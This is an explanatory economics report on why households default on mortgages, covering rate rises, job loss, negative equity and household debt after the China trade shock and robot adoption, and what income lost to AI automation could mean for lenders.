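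*Spending Responses to Interest Rate Movements* (NBER, 2026) treats rate rises and cuts alike, so it implies that higher rates would reduce spending by about as much as lower rates increase it. Some people would cut back because they could borrow less against their homes, even though they could afford their payments. Because fixed-rate mortgage deals expire at different times, the full effect takes about 50 months, according to the paper. If an AI boom kept British rates high for two years, a borrower who fixed for five years just before the boom would avoid the high rates, while one who fixed for five years near its end would keep paying them long afterward.

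### Borrowers after 2022

Central banks raised rates sharply from 2022, and in Ireland the effect on borrowers depended on the type of mortgage they had. According to *Mortgage borrowers missing payments during monetary tightening*, an analysis from the Central Bank of Ireland, fixed rates protected 60 per cent of borrowers in late 2022, typically for one to five years. People with tracker mortgages, which follow the European Central Bank's rate, paid the whole increase. Banks had passed on little of it to their other variable-rate customers by late 2023.

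European DataWarehouse reports in *Are Variable Interest Rates Driving Up Mortgage Delinquencies?* that in European countries offering both kinds of loan, variable-rate borrowers almost always miss more payments than fixed-rate borrowers. Higher payments may not explain the whole difference, because people who choose variable rates may have had less secure finances to begin with.

British borrowers who refinanced in 2023 and 2024 typically paid just under £200 a month more. The next round of increases looks smaller, but the expected rise has grown during 2026. In July, the Bank of England expected the typical borrower refinancing within two years to pay £45 more, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Mortgage repayments to rise just £45 over the next two years* (2026). The Bank's November estimate, which runs to the end of 2029, was about £100. Between the two reports, the typical two-year mortgage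 rate for someone borrowing 75 per cent of a home's value rose from 4.92 to 5.39 per cent.

Some borrowers face much larger increases than the typical figure. About 430,000 UK homeowners face a rise of more than £500 a month in their mortgage payments (Loc, 2026, *430,000 UK homeowners face £500+ monthly mortgage rises*). The Bank of England still considers households resilient overall, but warns that some are less able to absorb another shock.

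When interest rates rose in Canada, many variable-rate borrowers didn't pay more at first because their monthly payments were fixed. About a third of mortgage debt had a variable rate, and three-quarters of that had fixed payments, according to The Peak's *The mortgage market is feeling the heat*. As rates rose, more of each payment went to interest and less to repaying the loan. A $400,000 loan at 2 per cent over 25 years costs about $1,695 a month. Interest takes up that whole payment once the rate reaches about 5.1 per cent, the loan's trigger rate. Above that rate, the debt grows unless the borrower pays more. The Bank of Canada estimated that half of variable-rate mortgages had reached their trigger rate, which would raise payments for 13 per cent of all mortgage holders.

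Canadians with fixed-rate mortgages did not face higher rates until they renewed. According to the Bank of Canada (2026), the last five-year fixed-payment mortgages from the pandemic, about 12 per cent of all Canadian mortgages, were due to renew within a year of May 2026. Those borrowers' payments will rise by about 15 per cent on average.

So far, few Canadians have stopped paying their mortgages. Global News' *Mortgage delinquencies at 13-year high as Canadians fall behind on payments* (2026) reports that 0.32 per cent of mortgage balances, or about $1 in every $300, were more than 90 days late in the third quarter of 2026, the highest share in 13 years. In an August survey reported in The Canadian Press' *Homeowners managing higher mortgage payments despite concerns* (2026), 76 per cent of those who expected a higher payment said it would strain their finances, and more than half said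 they would cut back on non-essentials.

Rising incomes and longer loans help explain why so many borrowers have kept up. The Bank of Canada expected most borrowers to be earning more than at their last renewal, according to Wealth Professional's *A quiet payment hike awaits most mortgage holders*. The Bank also estimated that about half of those facing higher payments could avoid the increase by taking five more years to repay. At 5 per cent interest, extending a loan from 20 to 25 years lowers the payment by about 11 per cent. Workers whose pay had fallen because of automation would not have the higher income, and lenders might be less willing to extend their loans.

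Conditions are worse in Toronto, where house prices have fallen. Half of borrowers there hold less equity than when they took out their mortgage, according to Punwasi (2026), in *Bank of Canada and OSFI Warn 2027 Renewals Face a Rare Equity*. TD Economics' *Read the Fine Print* explains that they can still renew with their existing lender but may not be able to spread the loan over more years. TD considers the group at greatest risk small, mostly recent buyers in Toronto and Vancouver who paid near-peak prices. Among Toronto-area borrowers with large loans relative to their income, the share at least 60 days behind on payments rose from 0.78 to 1.33 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to MPA's *Refinancing at renewal is harder than many Canadians expect*.

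## What makes a borrower stop paying

Most borrowers who face higher payments or lower pay keep up with their mortgage. Economists disagree about why the others stop paying, and therefore about whether lost income or falling house prices is the greater danger. If owners stop paying whenever their home is worth less than their loan, a housing slump could cause mass default even if everyone kept their job. If they stop only when they run out of money, automation could cause defaults even while house prices are rising.

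### Three explanations of default

A strategic defaulter can afford the payments but walks away because of negative equity. A cash-flow defaulter has lost income or faces a large bill and can't pay, whatever the house is worth. In the double-trigger account, default requires both negative equity and a cash shortfall, because owners who lose income sell the house if they have equity, and owners with negative equity keep paying if they have the money.

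Owners who owe more than their house is worth can still have a financial reason to keep paying. Foote and Willen (2017), in *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis*, explain that owners who keep paying also keep the chance that prices will recover. Suppose a couple owe $300,000 on a house worth $260,000. They could default strategically, handing over the keys and leaving the lender with the $40,000 gap. Staying another year would cost them $8,000 more than renting a similar house, but would give them a one-in-four chance of selling for $36,000 more than they owe. That chance is worth $9,000 on average, a return of 12.5 per cent on the $8,000, and they can still default later if prices don't recover. They should keep paying if they have savings that earn 4 per cent, but stop if they would have to borrow the $8,000 on a credit card at 21 per cent. A loss of income can therefore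 lead even owners who weigh these returns to default, because they may have to borrow to keep paying.

A borrower's job, savings and credit score make a large difference to default. The original version of this theory implied that they would make none, because it assumed that people could borrow as much as they liked at the market rate. Among the Alt-A borrowers that Fuster and Willen studied, a credit score 100 points higher halved the risk of default. In a sample of borrowers who were behind on loans held by Freddie Mac, more than 40 per cent gave loss of income as a reason. And in Massachusetts, where house prices fell from 2006 to 2012, fewer than about 10 per cent of owners with negative equity in a given year went on to lose their homes.

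### When selling works and when it fails

An owner with enough equity can usually sell instead of defaulting. If the couple's house is worth $330,000 and selling costs 6 per cent of the price, they can repay the $300,000 loan and keep about $10,000. But if prices fall by 5 per cent, the sale leaves them about $5,000 short, and they may no longer have the savings to cover it.

Selling also requires a buyer who can get a loan. At 4 per cent, a buyer who can pay $1,910 a month can borrow $400,000 over 30 years. At 6 per cent, the same buyer can borrow only about $319,000. In a town where one large employer has automated its office, many of the likely buyers may have lost income too. The couple could try to borrow against their equity while they wait, but lenders are reluctant to lend to someone who has just lost a job.

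Foreclosures of homes with positive equity are common. In *What Triggers Mortgage Default?*, Low (2022) linked a survey of American borrowers to their mortgage records and found that only 52 per cent of those who lost their homes between 2015 and 2017 owed more than a sale would have raised after selling costs. Adding everyone who reported a disaster affecting their property raised the share to 57 per cent. The survey included only about 150 foreclosures, but Low's estimate from older research gives a similar split.

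Negative equity still makes foreclosure much more likely for any one owner, but owners with equity account for many foreclosures because there are far more of them. In January 2016, borrowers who owed 80 per cent of their home's value were about 18 times as common as those who owed 120 per cent. Even if each borrower who owed 120 per cent was five times as likely to lose the home, those who owed 80 per cent would account for nearly four times as many foreclosures.

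### Can't pay or won't pay

Mortgage records don't show what each household earns and spends, so researchers can't use them alone to find out whether defaulters could have paid. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2015) instead uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey that covers income, spending, savings and mortgages. The sample is 7,404 households with mortgages in 2009, 2011 and 2013. The paper counts borrowers as in default after two missed payments, although some of them later catch up.

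One study sorted households by the income left after the mortgage payment. About 70 per cent had enough to keep spending as much as the year before, while 7 per cent had less than the minimum the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to assess borrowers. The default rate was 1.4 per cent in the first group and 10.7 per cent in the second. It was almost 20 per cent among households that were below the minimum and also owed more than 90 per cent of their home's value.

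Lack of money greatly raises the risk of default, but even in the worst-placed group, four out of five households kept paying. Gerardi and colleagues suspect that those who kept paying drew on savings, credit cards or relatives. The median defaulter had $518 in cash and similar assets, while the median household in the whole sample had more than $6,000.

Gerardi and colleagues estimated the effect of lost income by itself by studying people who had lost their jobs, including through plant closures and layoffs. When the head of a household became unemployed, the chance of default rose by about five percentage points, the same effect as losing equity worth about 35 per cent of the home's value. Losing equity also added more to the risk when a household had little income to spare. When a loan rose from 75 to 125 per cent of the home's value, the estimated risk of default rose from 10 to 17 per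 cent for these households, and from 3 to 5 per cent for those with plenty of spare income.

The study's most disputed result is that 38 per cent of defaulters could have paid without spending less than the year before. Gerardi and colleagues call these defaults strategic, but a household's needs can change. If a family earns the same as last year but faces a $6,000 medical bill, last year's budget makes its mortgage look affordable when it isn't.

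### Owners with equity as a comparison group

*Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing how much income owners with negative and positive equity lose before they default. Negative equity can't explain why owners with positive equity default, so something else must have gone wrong for them. If owners with negative equity lose as much income, the same kinds of trouble probably explain their defaults too.

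Ganong and Noel linked the mortgage and current-account records of customers of JPMorgan Chase, a large American bank. They compared 86,693 defaulters with positive equity and 52,519 with negative equity between 2008 and 2015, counting three missed payments as a default. They measured how much monthly income had changed over the previous year as a share of the monthly mortgage payment:

| Borrowers | Change in monthly income, as a share of the mortgage payment |
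|---|---|
| Defaulters with positive equity | −92.8% |
| Defaulters with negative equity | −87.1% |
| All borrowers with negative equity, including those who kept paying | −0.9% |

If every default by an owner with negative equity had required a loss of income or similar trouble, the second figure would have matched the first. If such trouble had played no part, it would have matched the third. Its position between the two gives the share of defaults that required trouble of this kind:

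(87.1 − 0.9) ÷ (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%

That leaves 6 per cent as strategic. The share was small in every year of the study. It was higher, at 13 per cent, among those who missed three payments in a row. It was also higher, at between 11 and 13 per cent, among people who owed more than twice what their home was worth, but they made up 0.5 per cent of defaulters. The share was no higher in states where lenders can't pursue a defaulter's other assets.

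Many of the remaining 94 per cent might still have sold up or kept paying if they had had equity. To estimate how many, Ganong and Noel relied on the fact that house prices always swing more in some cities than in others when the wider region booms or slumps. On this evidence, negative equity raises the default rate by 43 per cent. For every 100 borrowers who would have defaulted without it, 143 default with it, so it accounts for 43 of every 143 defaults, or 30 per cent. Subtracting the 6 per cent that are strategic leaves 24 per cent attributable to the double trigger.

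| Explanation | Would the owner default with negative equity alone? | With lost income or similar trouble alone? | Share of defaults by owners with negative equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Yes | No | 6% |
| Cash flow | No | Yes | 70% |
| Double trigger | No | No | 24% |

The low figure for strategic default is more reliable than the split between the other two causes. It depends on the assumption that a crisis such as a job loss reduces income by about the same amount for owners with and without negative equity, which was true of unemployment in the bank's records. The 30 per cent share that requires negative equity varies more with the method. Ganong and Noel got about 25 per cent from a second set of loan records, and about 50 per cent when they applied their formula to another study's results for an unusual type of adjustable-rate loan.

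Low's survey helps explain why Gerardi and colleagues found so much more strategic default. It covered about 1,400 people who fell at least 90 days behind, mostly between 2014 and 2018. About a third reported no drop in income, job loss or cut in hours, much as in the earlier studies. But 92 per cent said they had worried about their payments or struggled to make them, and nearly all of these named at least one cause, such as illness, divorce or a higher payment. Almost two-thirds cited unexpected expenses, and 72 per cent reported two or more problems. Low estimates that only about 4 per cent of defaults were strategic.

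Defaulters might invent a hardship to avoid admitting that they had chosen to default, so Low checked for this using credit records, which people can't embellish. If many defaulters with negative equity had stopped paying by choice, fewer of them than of defaulters with equity should have been behind on other debts. But 86 per cent were at least 60 days late on another loan or card within two years of the survey, almost the same as the 88 per cent among defaulters with equity.

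Economists still disagree about why so few homeowners walk away when they owe more than the house is worth. In Ganong and Noel's model, default has to feel as costly as a permanent 25 per cent cut in consumption, perhaps because people are attached to their homes or fear losing access to credit. Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?*, argue that mild costs of default are enough to keep people paying once the model treats rents realistically, because someone who gives up a house has to pay rent instead.

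These studies look back at people who defaulted, so we can't tell from them how many people who lose income will default. The couple's $1,400 pay cut is 93 per cent of their $1,500 mortgage payment, almost exactly the average drop in income among Ganong and Noel's defaulters with equity. Most households that take such a cut still don't default.

### The American defaults of 2007–2010

Foote and Willen argue that job losses help explain why mortgage defaults started to rise in 2006, about two years before unemployment did. Some other analysts concluded from this timing that job losses had little to do with the defaults. In each year from 2005 to 2007, about 1.75 million Americans a month went from having a job to being unemployed. Those who couldn't pay their mortgage could sell or refinance while house prices were rising, but many couldn't once prices fell. If the share of newly unemployed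 people who default rises from 1 to 3 per cent, there are 35,000 more defaults a month without any increase in job losses.

Figures from American cities fit this explanation. Among owner-occupiers who owed more than 120 per cent of their home's value, 2.21 per cent defaulted in a given period in the cities with the highest unemployment, compared with 0.86 per cent in those with the lowest. Among owners with plenty of equity, the rates were almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.24 per cent. City averages can't prove that the unemployed were the ones defaulting, but the household studies support that conclusion.

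This account is harder to reconcile with Ganong and Noel's estimate that 70 per cent of defaulters with negative equity would have defaulted anyway. If so, falling prices caused fewer defaults than the timing suggests. The account and the estimate may both be right, because Ganong and Noel compare borrowers in the same region at the same time. Their estimate therefore leaves out any effect that a general fall in prices had on everyone, such as making it harder to refinance or find a buyer. Another possible reason is that borrowers with negative equity were also more likely to lose income. Before adjusting for such differences, Ganong and Noel found that these borrowers defaulted about 4.5 times as often as others, far more than the 43 per cent increase that negative equity itself caused.

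Rising payments on adjustable-rate loans caused fewer defaults than many people thought early in the crisis, when the usual explanation was that low introductory rates had expired and borrowers couldn't afford the new payments. In the bank records from 2008 onwards, the average payment due did not rise in the year before default. Market rates had fallen by then, so many resets lowered payments. Some borrowers did default because their payments went up, but resets can't explain most of the crisis. They could do more harm in an AI boom that kept interest rates high, because later resets would not lower payments.

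### Who borrowed, and what they expected

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi blamed the US mortgage crisis largely on the spread of credit to riskier borrowers. In a 2009 paper, they found that between 2002 and 2005 mortgage lending grew fastest in ZIP codes where many people had poor credit, even though incomes there were growing more slowly than elsewhere. On this view, lenders relaxed their standards and risky borrowers pushed up house prices, then defaults rose as prices fell.

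However, in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2014) found from data on individual borrowers that lending grew at every level of income and credit score. People whose incomes grew more still borrowed more. Middle- and high-income borrowers and those with good credit made up a larger share of missed payments in the crisis than before it. Schoar described the subprime crisis to MIT Sloan as "a prime crisis", though it was named after loans to people with poor credit.

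Lending can grow quickly in places with weak incomes without going mainly to people with weak incomes, because the people who buy homes in a poor district may earn more than those who already live there. Mian and Sufi objected that many applicants had exaggerated their earnings, which would make borrowers look richer than they were. In a follow-up paper, Adelino and colleagues report that this exaggeration does not explain their results.

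Prime borrowers can make up a larger share of defaults in a crisis and still be less risky than subprime borrowers. Suppose that in normal times 10 of 100 subprime borrowers and 9 of 900 prime borrowers default, and that in a crisis 30 subprime and 45 prime borrowers do. The prime borrowers' share of defaults rises from 47 to 60 per cent, but each subprime borrower is still six times as likely to default. Lending to risky borrowers may therefore explain why the crisis started where it did, while the much larger number of prime borrowers helps explain how big it became.

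Neither pattern explains why lenders thought the loans were safe. Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that financial insiders, borrowers and investors all made reasonable decisions given their beliefs about house prices, but that those beliefs were far too optimistic. They reject the popular story that insiders deceived naive borrowers and investors.

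A forecast by the investment bank Lehman Brothers supports this. In August 2005, its analysts estimated that if house prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years, pools of subprime mortgages would lose about 17 per cent of their value. If lenders recover half of each bad loan, about a third of borrowers would have to default to cause that loss. By 2010, J.P. Morgan's estimate of losses on one group of such loans had settled at about 23 per cent, because prices had fallen further than in Lehman's scenario. Lehman's analysts understood what a fall in prices would do, but they labelled that scenario a "meltdown". A bank could make the same mistake about pay if it knows how many of its borrowers would default if office wages fell by a fifth, but still lends as if that won't happen.

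### When the lost income doesn't come back

Most of this research concerns people who lost a job or faced a sudden bill, and many of them could expect to recover. In Low's survey, job loss was a less common cause of trouble among people who lost their homes than among those who caught up with their payments, while divorce and illness were more common. Low suggests that job losses were often comparatively mild. But the survey covers years when American unemployment was falling, and a claims processor whose occupation is disappearing may take much longer to recover.

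In theory, a lasting loss of income causes more defaults than a temporary one of the same size, because people cut back further when they don't expect their income to recover. There is little direct evidence for this. Gerardi and colleagues found that when unemployment reduced the income left after the mortgage by 10 per cent, the chance of default rose by about 1.5 percentage points. In a simple comparison between households, the same difference in income was associated with an increase of less than 0.4 points. They suggest that unemployment has a larger effect because it often does lasting damage to earnings. But when they used disabilities and shifts in state employment instead of unemployment, the effect was only 1.1 points, even though a disability that limits work can last for life. These estimates are too rough to show how much more a permanent loss raises the chance of default.

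The couple's budget shows why it matters whether a loss of income is permanent. Suppose they have no savings left and put their monthly shortfall of $910 on a credit card that charges 21 per cent. After a year they owe about $12,000. If the claims processor's hours are then restored, the couple have $490 a month to spare and can clear the debt in under three years. If the hours never return, interest has raised their shortfall to about $1,120 a month, and at some point the card company will stop lending to them.

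Forbearance has the same weakness. If their lender pauses the $1,500 mortgage payment for six months, the couple have $590 left over each month and can add about $3,500 to their $5,000 in savings, but they also owe $9,000 more. If the lost pay returns, they can repay that. If it doesn't, their savings run out in the sixteenth month instead of the sixth, and selling the home after the pause leaves them with about $1,000 instead of the roughly $10,000 they would have had at the start. The pause helps them only if they use the time to find better-paid work or a cheaper home.

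A couple who knew from the start that the pay cut was permanent would do better to sell early, while they still had savings and equity. Permanent losses could therefore lead to more sales and, where house prices hold up, fewer defaults than one might fear. But people rarely know, and the couple would be worst off if a permanent loss looked temporary. The insurer may say it is reviewing its staffing, for example, and they may reasonably wait months before giving up their home.

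Selling would also protect the lender more than the couple. The couple would no longer have a mortgage to default on, but they would have to find somewhere to live for $590 a month to balance their budget.

### Which bills go unpaid first

Credit card debt is unsecured, so there is no collateral for the borrower to sell or the lender to repossess, and the double trigger of negative equity and lost income doesn't apply. Whether people pay depends mainly on how much money they have and what happens if they stop paying. Someone who misses a card payment faces fees, a lower credit score and perhaps a lawsuit. Someone who stops paying a car loan can lose the car within months, and with it the means of getting to work. Foreclosure is the most serious threat, but it usually takes longest. A family that wants to keep its home and car therefore has good reason to stop paying the card first.

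The size of the shortfall can change the order in which a household misses payments. The couple's card and car payments come to $810 a month, so even if they stopped paying both, they would still be $100 short. The mortgage is the only debt large enough to close the gap by itself. A household that is short by $100 may never miss a mortgage payment, while one that loses a whole salary may have to miss one almost at once. Late card payments should therefore appear first if automation mostly reduces hours and pay, but missed mortgage payments could follow quickly if it eliminates jobs.

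Few mortgage defaulters keep up with all their other debts. Many in Low's survey had also made late payments on other debts. Ganong and Noel found that only about 10 per cent of defaulters with equity and 16 per cent of those with negative equity went straight from two missed mortgage payments to six while staying almost fully up to date on their cards and similar debts. Neither study shows which debt people stopped paying first. Low, for example, counts any late payment within two years of the survey.

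Some people do put the mortgage last when they can't pay all their bills. Low points out that they may do this if they expect the lender to offer easier terms. When one mortgage company began to offer generous terms to borrowers who were already behind, new defaults rose by 10 per cent, according to research that Ganong and Noel cite. Other debts can also cause mortgage default directly. Payments on them were among the three most common reasons that the defaulters in Low's study gave for falling behind. A borrower with plenty of home equity and a modest mortgage can still be at risk if a car loan and several credit cards take most of the income left after the mortgage payment.

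## Household debt where manufacturing jobs disappeared

Many of the jobs that American factory towns lost after 2000 never came back, so these towns show how a lasting loss of income affects borrowers. Chinese imports eliminated much of the work, and industrial robots eliminated some more. Economists have since tracked the workers who lost these jobs and, in some cases, their debts.

### Comparing one area with another

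Nobody can rerun the 2000s without Chinese imports, so economists compare places that faced more competition with places that faced less. They divide the United States into about 720 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. A typical measure of a zone's exposure is:

Exposure = sum over local industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in imports of its products)

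Suppose furniture imports rise by 10 percentage points as a share of American furniture spending. A zone where 20 percent of workers make furniture has an exposure of 2 points, and one where 2 percent do has an exposure of 0.2. If debts then grow faster in the first zone than in similar zones with little furniture-making, imports are the likely cause. Imports could also rise because an American industry was failing for its own reasons. To rule this out, many studies use the growth of Chinese sales to other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise due to China.

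This method measures gaps between places and can't show what happened to the country as a whole. The gap is 4 points if employment falls by 5 per cent in the furniture zone and 1 per cent elsewhere, or if it rises by 2 per cent in the zone and 6 per cent elsewhere. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, note that the overall American gain from trade with China is slightly above zero in economic models, even though some regions probably became poorer. A comparison of cities more and less exposed to AI would likewise miss anything that affected all borrowers at once, such as a rise in interest rates.

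### Places that recovered and people who didn't

China's share of the American market stopped growing around 2010, but the damage lasted at least until 2019, when the 2021 study ends. Import competition reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 1.5 percentage points, more than half of the total fall. About 86 per cent of that loss carried through to the overall employment rate, because few of the workers found jobs in other industries or moved away. Government payments rose in the affected areas, but the increase fell far short of the lost income, and most of it was in pensions and health cover for people who had left work for good.

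How well an area coped depended heavily on how many graduates it had. North Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 per cent of areas most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 per cent of working-age people in North Hickory worked in manufacturing and 16 per cent had a degree, compared with 17 per cent and 34 per cent in Raleigh. In areas with few graduates, total employment fell by about 2.5 points for every 1.7 points of factory employment lost, so other local businesses lost jobs too. In areas with many graduates, people moved away, work outside manufacturing expanded relative to the population, and the effect on income per head had faded by about 2016.

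*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 by linking earnings records to census data. It found that after 2010 the exposed areas gained more jobs in other industries than they had lost in manufacturing. But the new jobs were mostly in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants and schools, and almost all of them went to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were, and on average they never made up their lost earnings.

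An area can gain jobs while its employment rate falls. Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 70 work. Ten lose their factory jobs and stay, 15 newcomers arrive, and 12 of the newcomers find work. The town now has 72 workers instead of 70, but it also has 115 adults, so its employment rate has fallen from 70 to 63 per cent.

A mortgage lender depends on the borrower's income for the monthly payments and on the town's prosperity for the value of the house. Newcomers with jobs don't help a former factory worker make the payments, but they help support house prices, which limits the lender's losses if the worker defaults.

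### Robots instead of imports

Robots are a closer comparison to AI than imports are, because the work stays in the country and a machine does it. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used each area's mix of industries and the advances in robotics in each industry to measure its exposure to robots. The areas that later adopted the most robots had not been declining faster than others before 1990, which makes it less likely that robots were just adopted in places already in trouble.

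*Robots and Jobs* estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In an area with 150,000 adults and 100,000 workers, 100 extra robots would mean about 300 fewer people in work. A household with $7,000 a month in wages would lose about $29 a month if its pay fell by the average amount. Almost any borrower could absorb that, so the danger to lenders comes from the fall in employment.

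The effect of robots on jobs has differed between countries. In Germany, robots reduced manufacturing employment but gains in other sectors made up for it, according to research by Dauth and colleagues cited in *Robots and employment evidence from Italy* (2020). In China, Giuntella, Lu and Wang estimate in *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots* that a typical difference in exposure to robots reduced employment by 7.5 per cent and hourly wages by 9 per cent, while those who kept their jobs worked 14 per cent more hours. On these figures, someone who stayed in work earned about 4 per cent more a month despite the lower hourly pay. Only people who still have a job can work longer hours to keep up with loan payments.

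### What a lost job costs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's 1993 study of long-serving Pennsylvania workers gives the best-known estimate of what displaced workers lose. Those who left struggling firms lost an average of about 25 per cent of their annual earnings over the long term. Their pay began to fall before they left, and the losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

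If the claims processor brings home $4,000 of the couple's $7,000 a month, a lasting 25 per cent loss of that pay is $1,000 a month. The couple had $900 to spare, so they would be $100 short each month even after the claims processor found a new job.

Laid-off workers lose more when unemployment is high. In 2011, Davis and von Wachter estimated that men displaced in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so the lower figure is the better guide for now. For someone who earned $48,000 a year, it still comes to about $67,000. Both studies concern workers whose employers were in difficulty, whereas an insurer that automates its claims may be thriving. The loss could be larger if the whole occupation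 is shrinking.

### Borrowing against the house

*Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened to borrowers in areas hit by Chinese imports. It uses a 5 per cent sample of Americans with a credit record, which tracks each person's mortgages, car loans, card balances and late payments from 1999 onwards.

They measured exposure to Chinese competition by the cost of shipping. Freight adds a lot to the price of goods that are heavy for their value, so the American factories that made them had some protection from Chinese competitors. Across 379 industries, shipping in 1998 cost an average of 4.2 per cent of the price, ranging from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. By 2007, China's share of American spending had risen by 6 percentage points in the third of industries with the cheapest shipping and by only 2 points in the third with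 the most expensive. Shipping costs were not linked to productivity growth, so low shipping costs weren't just a sign of an industry in decline.

Household debt more than doubled nationally between 1999 and 2007, and it grew by 20 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of areas than in the least exposed fifth. Barrot and colleagues adjusted for other differences and compared areas whose exposure differed by one standard deviation, a typical gap. Households in the more exposed area lost an average of about $2,100 of income over eight years and took on an extra $470 to $950 of debt, or 22 to 45 cents for each dollar of lost income. The extra debt equals about a fifth of the typical difference in debt growth between areas, so most of that difference had other causes.

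Almost all of the extra debt was on mortgages. Homeowners who already had loans borrowed more against their homes, either by replacing the mortgage with a bigger one or through a home-equity line. Applications to refinance rose in exposed areas, but applications to buy homes and permits for new houses did not. Balances on credit cards and car loans hardly changed.

Homeowners could borrow this way only if their house had gone up in value. Where prices grew slowly, people in exposed areas borrowed no more against their homes than people in less exposed areas. Because heavy borrowing can push up prices, Barrot and colleagues also sorted areas by how easy it is to build there, which depends partly on geography. They again found the extra borrowing where building was difficult, and where a boom therefore raised prices most.

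Credit records don't show where people work, so the extra borrowers might not have been the people who lost income. Barrot and colleagues checked this with a household survey that covers both employment and debt. Among 723 people, those in more exposed industries had weaker income growth and took on more debt, and their spending did not fall measurably. The sample is small, but the results support the idea that people borrowed to maintain their standard of living.

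### Why people borrowed against a permanent loss

Standard economic theory recommends borrowing to cover a temporary loss of income and cutting back after a permanent one. In the version that Barrot and colleagues use, a household that can borrow freely takes on this much debt in a year:

Borrowing = (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − β*s*) × income shortfall

Here *s* is the share of the shortfall that remains a year later, and β (beta) is the weight people give to next year's spending compared with this year's. With β at 0.96, which matches an interest rate of about 4 per cent, the amounts are:

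| Share of the shortfall left after a year | Borrowing for each $10,000 lost |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| 50% | $9,600 |
| 90% | $7,400 |
| 98% | $3,400 |
| All of it | $0 |

The losses in factory towns turned out to be close to the bottom of the table, but people may not have known this when they borrowed. In a survey between 2000 and 2004, older Americans estimated their chance of finding an equally good job within a few months if they lost their current one. The average answer was 49 per cent in the most exposed third of areas, slightly higher than the 47 per cent in the least exposed third. But of those who stopped working, 34 per cent in the most exposed areas had a job two years later, compared with 44 per cent in the least exposed.

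The expected figure covers finding an equally good job within months, while the actual figure covers having any job after two years. Comparing areas is more informative, because people in the worse-hit areas were no more pessimistic than people elsewhere, although the difference is only weakly significant.

Some of the borrowing may have been sensible. It was strongest among middle-aged people with fairly good credit scores in richer, better-educated neighbourhoods, and earlier research suggests that such workers usually recover faster. Other borrowers may have known that their old income was gone but needed time to cut back, because a family can't quickly move to a smaller home.

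### The boom that hid the decline

Rising house prices also created jobs. In 2016, Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo argued that the housing boom had masked the decline of manufacturing between 2000 and 2006. Less-educated workers were losing factory jobs, but the boom increased demand for them in construction and related trades, so their employment rate fell less than it otherwise would have. When the housing market collapsed in 2007, the construction jobs disappeared, and the factory jobs these workers might once have gone back to were gone.

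After 2007, Chinese imports kept reducing incomes in the areas exposed to them, but household debt there levelled off and then fell, probably because people could no longer borrow against homes that were losing value.

Borrowing to replace lost pay can make a later default more likely. In a hypothetical example, a furniture worker moves in 2001 to a job that pays $1,000 a month less. The worker's family has a $200,000 house with a $160,000 interest-only mortgage, and it borrows $12,000 a year against the house to replace the lost pay.

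| | Without borrowing | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| House value in 2006, after rising 5% a year | $255,000 | $255,000 |
| Debt in 2006 | $160,000 | $220,000 |
| House value after a 25% fall | $191,000 | $191,000 |
| Equity after the fall | $31,000 | −$29,000 |

The family never misses a payment in the first five years, and it looks to its lender like a safe customer with $35,000 of equity. After house prices fall, it can't borrow any more. Its income is still $1,000 a month too low, and the extra $60,000 of debt costs another $350 a month at 7 per cent interest. It now has both parts of the double trigger, lost income and negative equity. Without the extra borrowing, it would have had to cut its spending in 2001, but could have sold the house in 2007 and repaid the loan.

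Barrot and colleagues find that after the boom, between 2007 and 2011, borrowers in exposed areas were more likely to fall behind on their mortgages and to face foreclosure, and their credit scores fell relative to those of other borrowers. Outcomes were worst where building was difficult, which is where people had borrowed most.

The effects on whole areas were modest. Across the sample, 11.5 per cent of people fell behind on a mortgage in those years and 3.9 per cent faced foreclosure. A typical difference in exposure to Chinese imports raised each figure by an estimated quarter of a percentage point or so, taking foreclosures from 3.9 to roughly 4.2 per cent. Chinese imports therefore made the foreclosure crisis somewhat worse in some places but did not cause it. The effect on displaced workers was probably much larger. If a tenth of residents accounted for the whole increase in foreclosures,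 their risk would have risen by almost three percentage points.

Data-centre construction could hide job losses in a similar way. It employs electricians and builders and has helped to raise share prices, so national employment and spending could hold up while office workers in jobs exposed to automation lose income. But a claims processor is less likely to become an electrician than a factory worker was to become a roofer, so not much of the new work might go to the people who lost theirs.

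### From factory workers to office workers

Automation may also reduce the wealth households can draw on. HRZone, a trade publication, describes research on about 300,000 households that compared people by how quickly their industry adopted robots. People in industries that adopted them faster built up significantly less wealth and had slower income growth and more unemployment. The article doesn't report on missed payments.

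In *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) tested how income lost to AI might affect a bank's mortgages. They argue that the borrowers whom credit-scoring models rate as safest are also the most exposed to AI, because the models give better scores to people with high incomes and stable jobs, and AI threatens many of those people. Banks hold the least capital against these borrowers' loans. In a simulated portfolio designed to resemble the French mortgage market, the capital banks would need rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest.

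Part of that contrast may reflect how low the initial risk was. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to everyone's chance of default, the risk doubles for a borrower who started at 0.2 per cent but rises by only 4 per cent for one who started at 5 per cent. The safest borrowers could still be the least likely to default. The study is also a stress test that assumes the effects of AI, so it can't show whether exposed borrowers are missing payments.

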